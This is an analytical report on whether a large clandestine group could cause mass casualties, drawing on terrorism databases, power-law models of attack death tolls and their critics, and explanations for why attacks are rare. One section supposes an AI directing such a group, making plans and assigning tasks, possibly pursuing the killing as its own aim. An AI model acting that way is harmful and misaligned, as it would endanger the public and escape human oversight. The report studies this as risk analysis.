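# Could a Large, Coordinated Group Cause Mass Casualties? Terrorist Organisations, Counter-Terrorism and Direction by AI

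## The question and the terms of the comparison

Terrorism is violence or the threat of violence, mostly against civilians, by people outside government for a political, religious or other cause. Most attacks kill few people. A small number have killed hundreds, and the deadliest, on 11 September 2001 in the United States, killed nearly 3,000. Researchers and governments have argued for decades about how much worse terrorism could get. Artificial intelligence has renewed the argument, because capable AI systems might supply some of what violent groups have lacked, such as technical advice, planning and perhaps even leadership.

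The question is how many people a hypothetical group would kill before the state stopped it. The group has several thousand members living in a working state, meaning a country whose police and courts reach all of its territory. They share the aim of killing as many other people as possible and act under a single plan. They have no army supporting them and control no territory.

Such a group would be very large compared with the terrorist organisations that usually come to mind. In Slate in 2009, the journalist Timothy Noah cited intelligence estimates that put al-Qaida's membership at the time as low as 200 or 300. The hypothetical group would also be unusually single-minded. The thought experiment assumes that its members are willing and its aim is extreme, so anything that still limits the death toll must be something other than a lack of willing members or intent.

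### The puzzle of the missing attacks

Attacks that kill hundreds are rare, although many people are angry and simple attacks look easy. Even small attacks are far less common than the number of sympathisers would suggest. In *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* (2017), Brian Michael Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, compared the number of sympathisers with the number of attackers. He cited opinion polls in which 5% of American Muslims expressed a favourable view of violent jihadists, and took this to mean roughly 60,000 men. Earlier jihadist attacks in the United States had killed about five people each. If each of the 60,000 had carried out an attack of that size, 300,000 people would have died. In the nearly 16 years after September 2001, 25 homegrown jihadists carried out attacks, killing fewer than 100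 people.

The calculation is rough, since answering a pollster doesn't commit anyone to act, and Jenkins himself stresses that approving of violence differs from being willing to commit it. But even if only one in a hundred of those men meant what he said, that would be 600 men, compared with the 25 who acted.

Officials had expected much worse. History News Network's *Why No More 9/11s?* collects some of their forecasts. In February 2003, for example, Tom Ridge, the first US Secretary of Homeland Security, publicly estimated an 80% chance of an attack within days. Terrorist recruiters were disappointed too. Charles Kurzman, the sociologist who wrote *The Missing Martyrs* (2011) about the puzzle, said in a Christian Century interview of the same title that terrorists complain on their own websites about how few Muslims join them.

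Five explanations come up again and again:

- Few people are willing to kill strangers.
- Most violent groups have limited aims, which indiscriminate killing would damage.
- Most would-be attackers have little skill.
- People who plot violence have trouble trusting and working with one another.
- Police and intelligence services stop many plots.

Stewart is the bluntest advocate of the first, arguing in a co-written article on terrorism and other risks that terrorism is rare outside war zones largely because there are hardly any terrorists there. In *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* (2010), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier agreed that terrorists were scarce and added that plots are hard to hold together and easy to bungle. On aims, he thought that after September 2001 al-Qaida needed spectacular attacks to impress its supporters, and that small ones were no longer worth the trouble.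 That might explain a shortage of small attacks, but not of large ones. The better argument for the shortage of large attacks concerns support. Slate recounts how al-Qaida in Iraq turned fellow Sunnis against it by attacking civilians, until Sunni militias joined the fight on the American side.

The effects of trouble cooperating and effective policing are hard to separate. Jenkins reports in the RAND commentary that American investigators thwarted more than three-quarters of the domestic plots after September 2001, though he concedes that some of those plots would have come to nothing anyway. He also suspects that conspiracies stay tiny because would-be attackers recruit nobody for fear of informers, an effect that arrest counts would not capture.

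The outcome of the thought experiment depends heavily on why attacks are rare. If the main reason is that few people want to commit them, several thousand willing people would be a terrible danger, because the main protection would already have failed. If the main reasons are instead lack of skill, lack of trust and effective policing, the same people might accomplish surprisingly little.

### Actors and levels of harm

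The actors to compare differ in size and, more importantly, in how exposed they are to the police. A lone attacker plans and acts alone. A cell is a handful of people who plan an attack together in secret. A clandestine group is a violent organisation that must hide from a working state to survive. A territorial armed group holds ground where the police cannot reach it. The state is at the far end of the range, with taxes, an army and laboratories that it does not need to hide.

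The most important of these boundaries is the one between clandestine groups and territorial armed groups. Moghadam (2015), writing on terrorism and civil war in the Middle East, gives the conventional view that secrecy and small size generally keep terrorist organisations from holding territory. De la Calle and Sánchez-Cuenca (2015), in *How Armed Groups Fight*, instead treat territory as the cause and tactics as the effect. They compared 122 armed groups and largely confirmed their conjecture that groups unable to take territory stay underground and rely mainly on bombings, while groups that hold it fight as guerrillas, meeting the enemy face to face.

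The several thousand people in the thought experiment live within reach of the police, so they form a clandestine group, whatever its size. A militia of the same size that governs a province is a poor comparison, because it has training grounds, stores and an open chain of command, none of which the clandestine group could keep for long.

This report defines a mass-casualty attack as one that kills at least 100 people and a catastrophic attack as one that kills at least 10,000. An existential attack would kill everyone, or do such damage that humanity never recovered. Very few terrorist attacks have killed as many as 1,000 people, which is a tenth of the threshold for a catastrophic attack.

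Other writers use the same terms for attacks of different sizes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the risk policy of the AI company xAI, in which "catastrophic malicious use events" begin at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Under the definitions above, that is a mass-casualty attack. Risk Management Solutions, a firm that models disasters for insurers, sets nearly the same threshold for what it calls macroterrorism: more than 100 deaths, 500 injuries or $1 billion in losses, or massive symbolic damage. One part of the US Defense Department uses a coarser scale, which grades consequences from one to four, according to *Danger Zone*, a review of terrorism risk models from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The scale gives the attacks of September 2001 as an example of a three and an existential threat as an example of a four, with no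 grade between them.

### Expected harm

A short formula helps to keep the arguments apart:

Expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often people try to carry out an attack, the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, and severity is the average number of people a successful attack kills. A foiled plot, one that the authorities stop before anyone carries it out, counts as an attempt that failed. With attempts counted per year, the answer comes out in deaths per year. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply the formula to AI and terrorism, but the idea is older. RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, a monograph on how the United States should divide security grants among its cities, multiplied threat, vulnerability and consequence, and defined the three terms precisely:

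Risk = P(attack) × P(damage, given an attack) × E(damage, given an attack that does damage)

P stands for a probability and E for an expected value, or long-run average. A threat in this scheme requires both intent and capability, so someone who wants to kill thousands but has no means of doing so is not a threat, and neither is a chemist who has the means but doesn't want to.

Suppose an invented group of 3,000 people splits into 600 cells of five. Each cell makes one attempt in a year, one attempt in five succeeds, and a successful attack kills ten people. The formula gives 600 × 0.2 × 10 = 1,200 deaths. That figure assumes that the last cell of the year has the same chance of success as the first, which is hard to believe, because after the first hundred attempts the police would devote almost all their effort to stopping the group. If only one attempt in fifty succeeded from then on,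 the total would fall to 300 deaths.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Deaths per success | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No police response | 600 | 20% | 10 | 1,200 |
| First 100 attempts | 100 | 20% | 10 | 200 |
| Remaining 500 attempts | 500 | 2% | 10 | 100 |

With the response included, the year's total is 300 deaths, a quarter of the first answer. The total is lower because the group's early attacks prompt a response that makes its later ones less likely to succeed, even though its members are as loyal and skilled as before.

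History offers some support for this. The September 2001 attacks succeeded, and the American invasion of Afghanistan that followed destroyed al-Qaida's training camps there and, according to Noah in Slate, captured or killed two-thirds of its leaders. Noah also gives the counterargument that the wars alienated much of the Muslim world, which could lead to more attempts in later years, even if each is less likely to succeed.

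The evidence on whether one attack prompts others is mixed. Jenkins, Willis and Han (2016), in *Do Significant Terrorist Attacks Increase the Risk of Further Attacks?*, searched records of terrorism in the United States and Europe from 1970 to 2013 and found no clustering around major attacks since 1994. This could mean that major attacks inspire nobody, or that they inspire a few people whom the extra security then stops. The pattern may differ elsewhere. One study reviewed in *Danger Zone* modelled attacks in three Southeast Asian countries as "self-exciting", meaning that each attack raises the probability of more for a time. Another found signs of imitation after vehicle attacks with many casualties. A study of suicide attacks found no clear copycat effect.

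Success and severity also depend on each other. Suppose half of the 600 cells plan simple attacks, which succeed half the time and kill two people each, and the other half plan ambitious ones, which succeed one time in fifty and kill 200 each. The simple attacks kill 300 people and the ambitious ones 1,200, for a total of 1,500. An analyst who multiplied the 600 cells by the average success rate (26%) and the average death toll (101) would get almost 16,000. The error comes from averaging the death tolls over all plots. The formula requires the average over successful plots, nearly all of which are small. The repeated "given" in RAND's wording specifies this, but it prevents the error only if the people who fill in the numbers follow it.

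*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) argued that the three-factor formula could misdirect spending on protection. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) went further and argued for dropping it, because correlations among the factors can reverse the rankings it produces. Brown and Cox also object that attackers know things analysts do not, and can respond to the analysts' estimates. If a government publishes a list of the places it thinks safe, the list may stop being true. These are strong objections to using the formula for forecasting or for dividing a budget. They apply less to using it to ask which of the three factors would change if a claim about terrorism were true, and how that change would affect the other two.

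*Danger Zone* summarises a study of nearly 400 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2008, which found that larger and more experienced groups attacked more often but that their attacks were no deadlier on average. These groups had the usual range of aims, and a group whose members all wanted the highest possible death toll might use its numbers differently. Still, the finding counts against any estimate that simply scales the severity of attacks with membership.

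An average can also hide the outcome that matters most. A steady 1,000 deaths a year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a million deaths have the same expected harm, but no government would prepare for them in the same way. RAND's monograph acknowledges that expected values often misrepresent rare and extreme events, but uses them anyway because there is so little historical information about the extremes.

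### Helped by an AI, directed by an AI

In the thought experiment, an AI could either help the group or direct it. An AI helps a group when the members decide what to do and use the system as they might use a library or a hired expert. Uplift is the ability they gain beyond what other sources would have given them. An AI directs a group when it makes the plan, assigns the tasks and adjusts them as events unfold, while people carry them out.

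The distinction has appeared in AI risk research before. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an earlier scheme that sorts global catastrophic risks by whether they involve the agency of humans, the agency of an AI, or some relation between the two. The xAI policy also mentions requests that a model act as "an agent or tool of mass violence" alongside requests for instructions. Both kinds of request come from a person, however, and an AI could direct a group without being asked.

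Help from AI and direction by AI bear on different explanations for why so few of these attacks have happened. Help mostly makes up for poor skill, so it should first raise the success rate. Direction makes cooperation easier, since a single planner would take over work that leaders and lieutenants now do for one another, with some risk of betrayal each time. A shortage of willing people might also matter less under direction. A group that only receives help still needs members who want the killing. Under direction, the aim might belong to a human founder who has handed over the planning, or to the AI itself, and in either case some of the people doing the work might not know what it was for.

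The evidence for the two cases differs as well. Investigators can look at what an attacker asked a chatbot and judge what the answers added. A group under AI command would also raise the questions of whether people would obey such a leader and whether its developer or the police would notice first. Counter-terrorism agencies would have AI too. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from a Washington research institute, argues that the tools that empower extremists will strengthen counter-terrorism at the same time, often with substantial harm to privacy and civil liberties.

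## How deadly terrorist attacks have been

The Global Terrorism Database, compiled by researchers at the University of Maryland, is the main public record of terrorist attacks and goes back to 1970. It excludes violence by governments. *50 Years of Mass-Fatality Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Hertelendy and colleagues, 2021) sorts 168,003 attacks from the database, from 1970 to 2019, by the number of people killed. Just over half (50.7%) killed nobody, and 40.1% killed between one and ten people. Only 149 attacks, fewer than one in a thousand, killed more than 100. The death toll is unknown for 5.4% of the attacks.

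Adding up the bands shows how quickly the count falls as the threshold rises:

| Attacks that killed | Number, 1970–2019 | Share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 person | 73,701 | 43.9% |
| More than 10 | 6,345 | 3.8% |
| More than 50 | 554 | 0.33% |
| More than 100 | 149 | 0.09% |

The number of attacks keeps falling as the death toll rises above 100. The criminologist Gary LaFree wrote in *Six reasons why stopping terrorism is so challenging* (2017) that only 17 of the more than 156,000 attacks then in the database had killed more than 300 people. Apart from the attacks of September 2001, no attack in the United States in half a century had killed more than 200. The next deadliest was the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168.

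Milton (2025) argues in *A Preliminary Examination of the Prevalence and Correlates of Mass Casualty Terrorist Attacks* that how common mass-casualty terrorism looks depends on the threshold used to define it. The wording of the threshold can also matter. In 2025, three attacks worldwide had reported death tolls of at least 100, but two of those tolls were exactly 100, so only one attack was reported to have killed more than 100 people. Estimates of deaths in remote places are often round numbers, so they tend to fall exactly on the threshold.

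The number of attacks counted depends as much on the definition of terrorism as on the threshold. The RAND-MIPT database, from the RAND Corporation and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism, lists 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The Global Terrorism Database lists about 38,000 for almost the same years, partly because its definition is broader. For example, it includes a massacre of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda in April 1994, which RAND-MIPT leaves out and many people would call genocide rather than terrorism.

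### Where the deaths are now

The Global Terrorism Database figures in Our World in Data's *Number of terrorist attacks* (2023) stop in 2021. More recent totals are in the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026), which uses TerrorismTracker, a commercial database that begins in 2007. The briefing counts 5,582 deaths in 2,944 attacks in 2025. That is the lowest number of deaths in the series and about half the 2015 peak of 10,882.

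Just under 70% of those deaths were in Pakistan, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Sahel, the belt of land south of the Sahara, had more than half of the world total, up from under 1% in 2007. According to the institute's full report, *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), only 1% of the deaths were outside countries affected by conflict.

The twenty deadliest attacks of 2025 were all in sub-Saharan Africa, and the institute links them all to al-Shabaab, Boko Haram or affiliates of Islamic State and al-Qaida. About half were assaults on soldiers, which another database might class as warfare. Attacks in Western countries killed 57 people that year. The deadliest, at Bondi Beach in Australia, killed 15, and the institute calls it a mass-casualty attack, although its toll is far below 100.

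Armed groups can gather and move in large numbers in most of these places, so the high death tolls there are weak evidence of what the hidden group in the thought experiment could do. But one quiet year in the West does not limit how deadly a future attack could be. The deadliest attack worldwide each year killed 120 people in 2025, 237 in 2024 and more than 1,100 in 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel.

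### One curve for small and large attacks

Swings this large are typical of a heavy-tailed quantity, one whose rare extreme values are much larger than its ordinary ones. Wealth and the sizes of earthquakes are heavy-tailed, but human height is not, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult.

Aaron Clauset, Maxwell Young and Kristian Gleditsch found in 2007 that deaths in terrorist attacks roughly follow a power law, a particular kind of heavy-tailed curve. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, then used the curve to ask how surprising the attacks of September 2001 were. In a power law, the probability that an attack kills exactly x people is proportional to x raised to a negative power:

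P(x) ∝ x^(−α), for x at or above a starting point x_min

The exponent α sets how fast large attacks thin out. It is often easier to work with the chance that an attack in the tail, meaning one at or above the starting point, kills x people or more:

P(at least x) = (x / x_min)^(−(α − 1))

With an exponent of 2.4, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 10, because 10^1.4 is about 25. Attacks that kill at least 1,000 are about 25 times rarer again. The ratio is the same for every tenfold increase in deaths, so large and small attacks follow one pattern, with no size at which a separate class of giant attacks begins.

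Clauset and Woodard fitted the curve to the 13,274 deadly attacks in RAND-MIPT. For any given starting point, a standard formula gives a close approximation to the best exponent:

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min)

Here n is the number of attacks in the tail and x_i is the death toll of each one. The further the death tolls are above the starting point, the larger the sum and the smaller the exponent, which means a fatter tail. To choose the starting point, the method tries each possible value and keeps the one that minimises the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data. The resulting tail starts at 10 deaths, has an exponent of 2.4, plus or minus 0.1, and contains 994 attacks, or 7.5% of the total.

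The fit passed a reasonable test, in which about 40% of artificial samples drawn from the fitted curve strayed from it at least as far as the real data did. But two other curves, the log-normal and the stretched exponential, fitted about equally well over the range of the data. Both eventually fall faster than a power law, so they give very large attacks a lower probability.

### The chance of an attack like 11 September

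Clauset and Woodard's three-step calculation for an attack as deadly as 11 September 2001 uses 2,749 deaths, the toll in New York alone.

1. The chance that one attack in the tail kills at least 2,749 people is (2,749 / 10)^(−1.4) ≈ 0.000385, or about 1 in 2,600.
2. Among 994 such attacks, the expected number that deadly is 994 × 0.000385 ≈ 0.38.
3. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38) ≈ 0.32.

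If the curve is right, there was about a 32% chance of at least one such attack somewhere in the world between 1968 and 2007. This figure assumes that attacks are independent and that each had the same chance of being that deadly.

Clauset and Woodard's published range is 11–35%, and most of its width comes from the choice of curve:

| Curve | Chance of at least one attack, 1968–2007 | 90% confidence interval |
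|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting point re-estimated | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The hand calculation treats the exponent as known exactly. Clauset and Woodard instead removed the September 2001 attack, drew 10,000 random resamples of the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to each and averaged the answers. They also used a version of the power law for whole numbers, such as death counts. With the starting point fixed at 10 deaths, these changes lower the answer only from 32% to 30%. Letting the starting point vary raises it to 35%, because in about 15% of the resamples the fitted curve started at four or five deaths and had a fatter tail.

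The result depends more on the exponent than on the refinements. Repeating the hand calculation with an exponent of 2.5 gives 20%, and with 2.3 it gives 49%, though both exponents are within the stated margin of error. The result also depends on where the tail starts. If it starts at one death, the original exponent gives only 18%, but this would also mean that 4% of deadly attacks kill ten or more people, when the real share is 7.5%.

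The September 2001 attack was nearly six times as deadly as the next-largest attack in the data, but its size was not a statistical outlier on any of these estimates. Clauset and Woodard would have called it one only if the estimated probability had been below about 1%. They conclude that the processes behind large attacks may not differ fundamentally from those behind small ones.

The curve alone does not support that conclusion, because many different causes can add up to a smooth distribution. Milton found that some characteristics of countries and groups were associated with both smaller and mass-casualty attacks, while others were associated with only one of the two. Given these statistics, the size of the September 2001 attacks is not a reason to treat them as a special case, but the statistics do not show that the people who plan the largest attacks resemble those who plan the smallest.

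The estimates are less certain for rich countries, which are closer to the setting of the thought experiment. Members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, mostly wealthy democracies, had 5.3% of the deadly attacks. Fitting the curve to all of these attacks gave a 3% chance of an attack as deadly as those of September 2001 over the forty years. Fitting it only to the attacks with at least ten deaths gave a 22% chance, with an interval from 4% to 50%.

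Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack on that scale in 2012–2021. They put it at 4–12% if the world had 400 deadly attacks a year, 19–46% with about 2,000, and 64–94% with 10,000. No such attack happened, but this is weak evidence about the method, since even with 2,000 attacks a year, a decade without one was more likely than not.

### Extending the curve to 100,000 deaths

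Nothing in the formula stops at 2,749. With the same exponent and the same 994 attacks, it gives an answer for any death toll:

| Deaths, at least | Expected number of attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | Almost certain |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 79% |
| 2,749 | 0.38 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 0.063 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 0.0025 | 0.25% |

Read literally, the last two rows mean a 6% chance of a catastrophic attack over four decades and a 1-in-400 chance of one that kills at least 100,000 people. The second figure would be alarming if it were reliable. No attack of that size has occurred, yet the figure implies that such attacks would kill more than six people a year on average, even if each killed only 100,000.

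Extending the curve to 100,000 deaths is not reliable. Apart from the September 2001 attacks, no attack in the RAND-MIPT data killed more than about 500 people, so 100,000 deaths is 200 times the second-largest observation. That far out, small errors in the exponent change the estimate considerably. An exponent of 2.3 instead of 2.4 raises the chance of 100,000 deaths to 0.6%, and an exponent of 2.5 lowers it to 0.1%.

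There is also a mathematical reason to expect the pattern to break somewhere. Clauset and Woodard estimated an exponent of 1.92 for attacks before 1998, most of them international. A power law with an exponent of 2 or less has an infinite average, so if this one continued forever, the expected death toll of an international attack would be infinite. The world's population is finite, so the curve must eventually bend downwards, but the data cannot show where.

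Under the fitted power law, the historical record would have a one in twenty chance of including an attack with about 12,000 deaths or more, and a one in a hundred chance of including one with about 37,000 or more. In *Discussion of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"*, the statistician George Mohler (2013) asked whether knives or firearms could ever kill so many people in one event. If they can't, either the power law doesn't hold for attacks that large or attacks with different weapons shouldn't be fitted with a single curve.

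The death tolls of shootings and bombings cannot be used to estimate how many people a contagious disease would kill. Chemical and biological attacks are so rare in the record that Clauset and Woodard's estimate of the chance that one would kill as many people as the September 2001 attacks ranged from zero to 8.5%. Very deadly attacks could become more likely than past data suggest with a new kind of weapon, or less likely with a new defence. The record also reflects the precautions that governments took at the time, so it does not show what terrorists would have done if nobody had tried to stop them.

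### What the critics said

Mohler's article was one of six comments that the *Annals of Applied Statistics* published alongside the paper. His most damaging criticism was that the fitted line matched the deadliest attacks poorly. The method chooses a starting point that gives a good match across the whole tail, where medium-sized attacks greatly outnumber the largest. For explosives, the deadliest 40 to 50 attacks departed noticeably from the line. When Mohler let the slope change at 80 deaths, the estimated chance of a bombing as deadly as the September 2001 attacks fell from 37% to about 4%. He conceded that 43 attacks above the break might be too few to settle the matter.

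The Global Terrorism Database gives some support to his suspicion. If death tolls followed a power law with an exponent of 2.4, more than one in five attacks that kill over 100 people would kill over 300. The actual share is about one in nine, judging by counts from LaFree and from Tin and colleagues, which cover slightly different years. Clauset and Woodard's fit to this database gave a steeper exponent of 2.91, but only for attacks with at least 39 deaths. The power law also fitted poorly, which they suggested was because many death tolls were round numbers. Their estimate for September 2001 from these data was 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%, which is too wide to be much use.

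In a comment on the paper, Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested how reliable its uncertainty intervals were. They generated artificial data with a known true probability, applied the paper's method and checked how often its 90% intervals contained that probability. The intervals did so about 90% of the time in four of the six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. Schoenberg (2013) was impressed by how well a simple curve described such messy data, but suggested a tapered version that falls off faster for the deadliest attacks, as some researchers have proposed for wildfire sizes.

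Other critics objected to treating forty years of terrorism as a single process. Gill (2013) pointed out that Western Europe's violent groups had largely faded while terrorism had grown in places such as India, so the attacks could hardly all have come from one unchanging distribution. He also noted that the databases omit most attacks that planners cancelled or authorities thwarted. White (2013) compared the problem to forecasting assassinations of American presidents. No president had been assassinated by 1864, so a forecast based on history would have predicted none over the next forty years, but assassins killed three by 1901. A forecast in 1902 based on the preceding forty years would have predicted about five in the twentieth century, but only one more president was assassinated.

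In *Rejoinder of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"* (2013), Clauset and Woodard accepted that more flexible curves might fit well. But they worried that moving the starting point changes how many attacks there are to fit, and that a curve with more adjustable parts can fit chance patterns in a handful of extreme attacks. Simple curves offer some protection against this. They also argued that the power law deserved some priority because it was the only candidate with published explanations of how it might arise.

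The warning about flexible curves is fair, and it applies to Mohler's break at 80 deaths, which he chose by eye. But a model's simplicity justifies estimates within the range of the data better than estimates far outside it. The 11–35% figure for September 2001 is a reasonable summary of a very uncertain quantity, while the 0.25% figure for 100,000 deaths depends almost entirely on the assumption that the line stays straight.

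The curve also describes attacks worldwide, not those of any one group. Under the fitted curve, the chance that a deadly attack kills at least 2,749 people is about 1 in 35,000, averaged over all deadly attacks, including those that kill fewer than ten. The invented group of 3,000 people would carry out 120 successful attacks if the police did not respond. If those attacks resembled the world's, the group would have about a 1-in-300 chance of matching September 2001, but its attacks might be different because its aim is extreme.

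### Groups that merge and break up

The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues proposed one explanation for the power law. Their model starts with a fixed number of fighters, divided into units of various sizes. At each step the model picks a unit at random, with larger units more likely to be picked. Usually that unit merges with another. Occasionally it breaks up into individuals, as a group might after arrests or a quarrel, and the members begin to regroup.

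After many steps, the sizes of the units settle into a stable pattern, with many small units and a few very large ones. If break-ups are rare, the sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 2.5 over a wide range. The last assumption is that a unit's attacks kill people in proportion to its size. Deaths then follow the same power law as the unit sizes, without anyone intending it.

The main evidence for the model is that its predicted exponent of 2.5 is close to the 2.4 from RAND-MIPT. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the exponent was 1.92 for the mostly international attacks and 2.91 in the upper tail of the Global Terrorism Database. The link between size and deaths is also doubtful. Nineteen hijackers carried out the September 2001 attacks, and *Danger Zone*, which studied nearly 400 groups, found that larger organisations did not carry out deadlier attacks on average. A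 defender of the model can reply that its units are the people behind a single attack, not whole organisations, but few reliable counts of those people exist to test it with.

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch sketched a model that produces the same curve without any units merging or splitting. In their model, longer planning makes an attack deadlier but also gives the authorities more time to stop it. If 62% of plots fail each time their planners try to double the potential death toll, the surviving plots follow a power law with an exponent of 2.4, because the remaining 38% is about 2^(−1.4). Clauset and Woodard say in their rejoinder that researchers still disagree about which explanation is correct, if any.

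If deaths rise in proportion to the number of people behind an attack, as in one model, several thousand people following a single plan would be far more dangerous than the same people in small cells. If ambition mainly increases the chance that a plot fails, as in the other, most of the group's largest plots would fail before killing anyone. Both models fit the distribution of death tolls, so we can't tell from it which of these would happen.

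## How many people want to kill on a large scale

Both explanations of the power law start from people who already want to attack. The number of such people is hard to establish, partly because the evidence mixes several attitudes. Some people may sympathise with violence but never take part in it, and others may be willing to commit violence only against soldiers or a particular politician. Fewer people want to kill as many strangers as they can, and fewer still want humanity to end.

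### From sympathy to action

*How big are risks from non-state actors?* (Rose Hadshar, 2022) compares the number of terrorist attacks with population size, using yearly averages from the Global Terrorism Database for 2010–2019. The world had about 10,600 attacks a year, or one for every 700,000 people. Western countries had 274 a year, or one for every 3 million. These rates include attacks of every size.

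Hadshar also collected polls on support for violence. Dividing the yearly number of attacks by the number of sympathisers gives a rough measure of how rarely sympathy leads to action:

| People who hold the view | Number | Related attacks per year | Attacks per million sympathisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Irish people with "a lot of sympathy" for republican violence | 94,300 | 24.7 | 262 |
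| Northern Irish people with "a lot of sympathy" for loyalist violence | 56,600 | 4.6 | 81 |
| US Muslims who think suicide bombing in defence of Islam is sometimes justified | 179,000 | 4.2 | 23 |
| UK Muslims with sympathy for suicide bombers | 127,000 | 1.5 | 12 |
| US Republicans who think political violence is sometimes justified | 77.4 million | 16.4 | 0.21 |
| US Democrats who think political violence is sometimes justified | 57.5 million | 2.2 | 0.04 |

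Hadshar cautions against using such figures to rank the groups. She chose groups for which she could find data, and the surveys come from different years and used different questions. The figures for the two American parties average several questions, including whether violence against the government is ever justified, and a peaceful person might well say yes to that. She also suspects that moderate Muslims are less likely than moderate Democrats to endorse violence in a poll, because Islamist terrorism is such a charged subject. If so, the Muslims who do endorse it are a more extreme group, and the rate for them looks higher. One person can also carry out several attacks, so the number of attacks may differ from the number of attackers.

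The gap between sympathy and action is too wide for these problems to explain. Even among the strongest republican sympathisers in Northern Ireland, which has a long history of organised violence, there was one attack a year for every 3,800 people. Counting arrests narrows the gap only slightly. American prosecutors charged an average of 40 people a year with jihadist terrorism in the two years that Hadshar sampled, and about 60 Americans a year tried to join Islamic State. Together that is fewer than one in a thousand of the 179,000 sympathisers.

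Membership of a violent organisation doesn't guarantee action either. Hadshar cites a BBC figure of 12,500 loyalist paramilitaries in Northern Ireland in 2020, although another source she mentions gives several hundred. Loyalists carried out fewer than five attacks a year, which is few for either number of members.

### What willing people could do with simple means

Jenkins calculated for RAND that 60,000 sympathisers would kill 300,000 people if they all carried out attacks that need almost no skill or preparation. He left the 2016 attack in Nice, which killed 86 people, out of his average for vehicle attacks so that one exceptional case would not inflate the result. He pointed out that if only 1% of the sympathisers acted, they would still kill more people than died in the attacks of September 2001.

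Jenkins's estimate of 300,000 deaths is somewhat too high even on his own figures. He assumed five deaths per man, but five is the average per attack. The 20 American attacks were carried out by 25 people and killed fewer than 100, an average of fewer than four deaths per attacker, so 60,000 men would kill fewer than 240,000 people. Jenkins also assumed that every attempt would succeed. He reported that fewer than one in four American plots did, and at that success rate the 60,000 men would kill fewer than 60,000 people.

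By the same arithmetic, the hypothetical group of 3,000 people would kill just under 3,000 if each member attacked alone. That is roughly the death toll of the September 11 attacks, and it would require no unusual weapons or skill, though no single attack would have to cause mass casualties. The police would respond long before the last member acted, so the real total would be lower, but it would still be far higher than anything a Western country has suffered from homegrown terrorists.

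If the authorities stopped three-quarters of the plots, there were at least 80 in all, since 20 attacks went ahead. Jenkins notes that most plots involved one person, so perhaps 100 of the 60,000 men, or one in 600, got as far as plotting an attack in nearly 16 years. Police work explains why most of those 100 killed nobody. Most of the other 59,900 were probably unwilling to act, although fear of arrest must have put some of them off. This fits Mueller and Stewart's view that there are few terrorists to catch. At one in 600, it would take 1.8 million sympathisers to produce 3,000 people who would plot an attack.

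Jenkins thought that so few people took up jihadist violence partly because many sympathisers were satisfied with boasting and making threats online. He added that jihadist propaganda mostly reaches people who look for it, and he doubted that recruiters could remotely persuade unreceptive people to kill.

A few people with an ambitious plan and an organisation behind them have killed far more people than a much larger number of attackers without these. The Cato Institute's *A Minuscule Possibility* counts 230 foreign-born terrorists who killed 3,046 people on American soil between 1975 and 2023. The 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 killed about 98% of those victims, and the other 211 terrorists killed about 60 people between them.

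### Why most groups limit the killing

Most people who are willing to kill for a cause don't want to kill as many people as possible. Jenkins famously wrote that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead." His *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* (1975) argued that terrorists' power came from spreading fear and gaining publicity, and that for the most part they had no interest in a holocaust. *Terrorism and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* (1976) added that mass casualties would not serve their goals and could alienate the population.

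Three decades later, Jenkins, in *The New Age of Terrorism*, described what had held them back. Besides limited access to weapons, terrorists had a sense of morality and an image of themselves to protect. They also had practical worries:

- Killing on a large scale could split the group, since some members would find it intolerable.
- It could alienate the people the group claimed to represent.
- It could provoke public outrage and a crackdown.

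The political scientist David Tucker (2001), in *What's New About the New Terrorism and How Dangerous Is It?*, gives the examples of Egypt and Algeria, where Islamists ignored such worries and used extreme violence, and their own supporters and sympathisers turned against them. He argues that this can happen even to a group that cares nothing for public opinion, because the public and the government will react anyway.

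These restraints would be much weaker in the thought experiment. The group has no population to win over and no demand that a government could grant. Its members have already accepted mass killing, so a massacre would not shock them into leaving. They would still fear a crackdown, but only as a reason to delay or to strike everywhere at once.

### The "new terrorism" and its critics

In the 1990s a number of researchers came to believe that the old restraints were failing. Judith Miller, reviewing a later book by Jenkins in *Catastrophe Update*, recalls that Bruce Hoffman, a former RAND colleague whom Jenkins had mentored, challenged Jenkins's saying almost 20 years after he first wrote it. Tucker summarises the "new terrorism" thesis as the claim that loose networks and amateurs were replacing the old hierarchies and were more willing to kill on a large scale. Religion was central to the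 argument, because believers who divide the world into the saved and the damned have no wider public to offend, and those who expect a new order may welcome the destruction of the old one.

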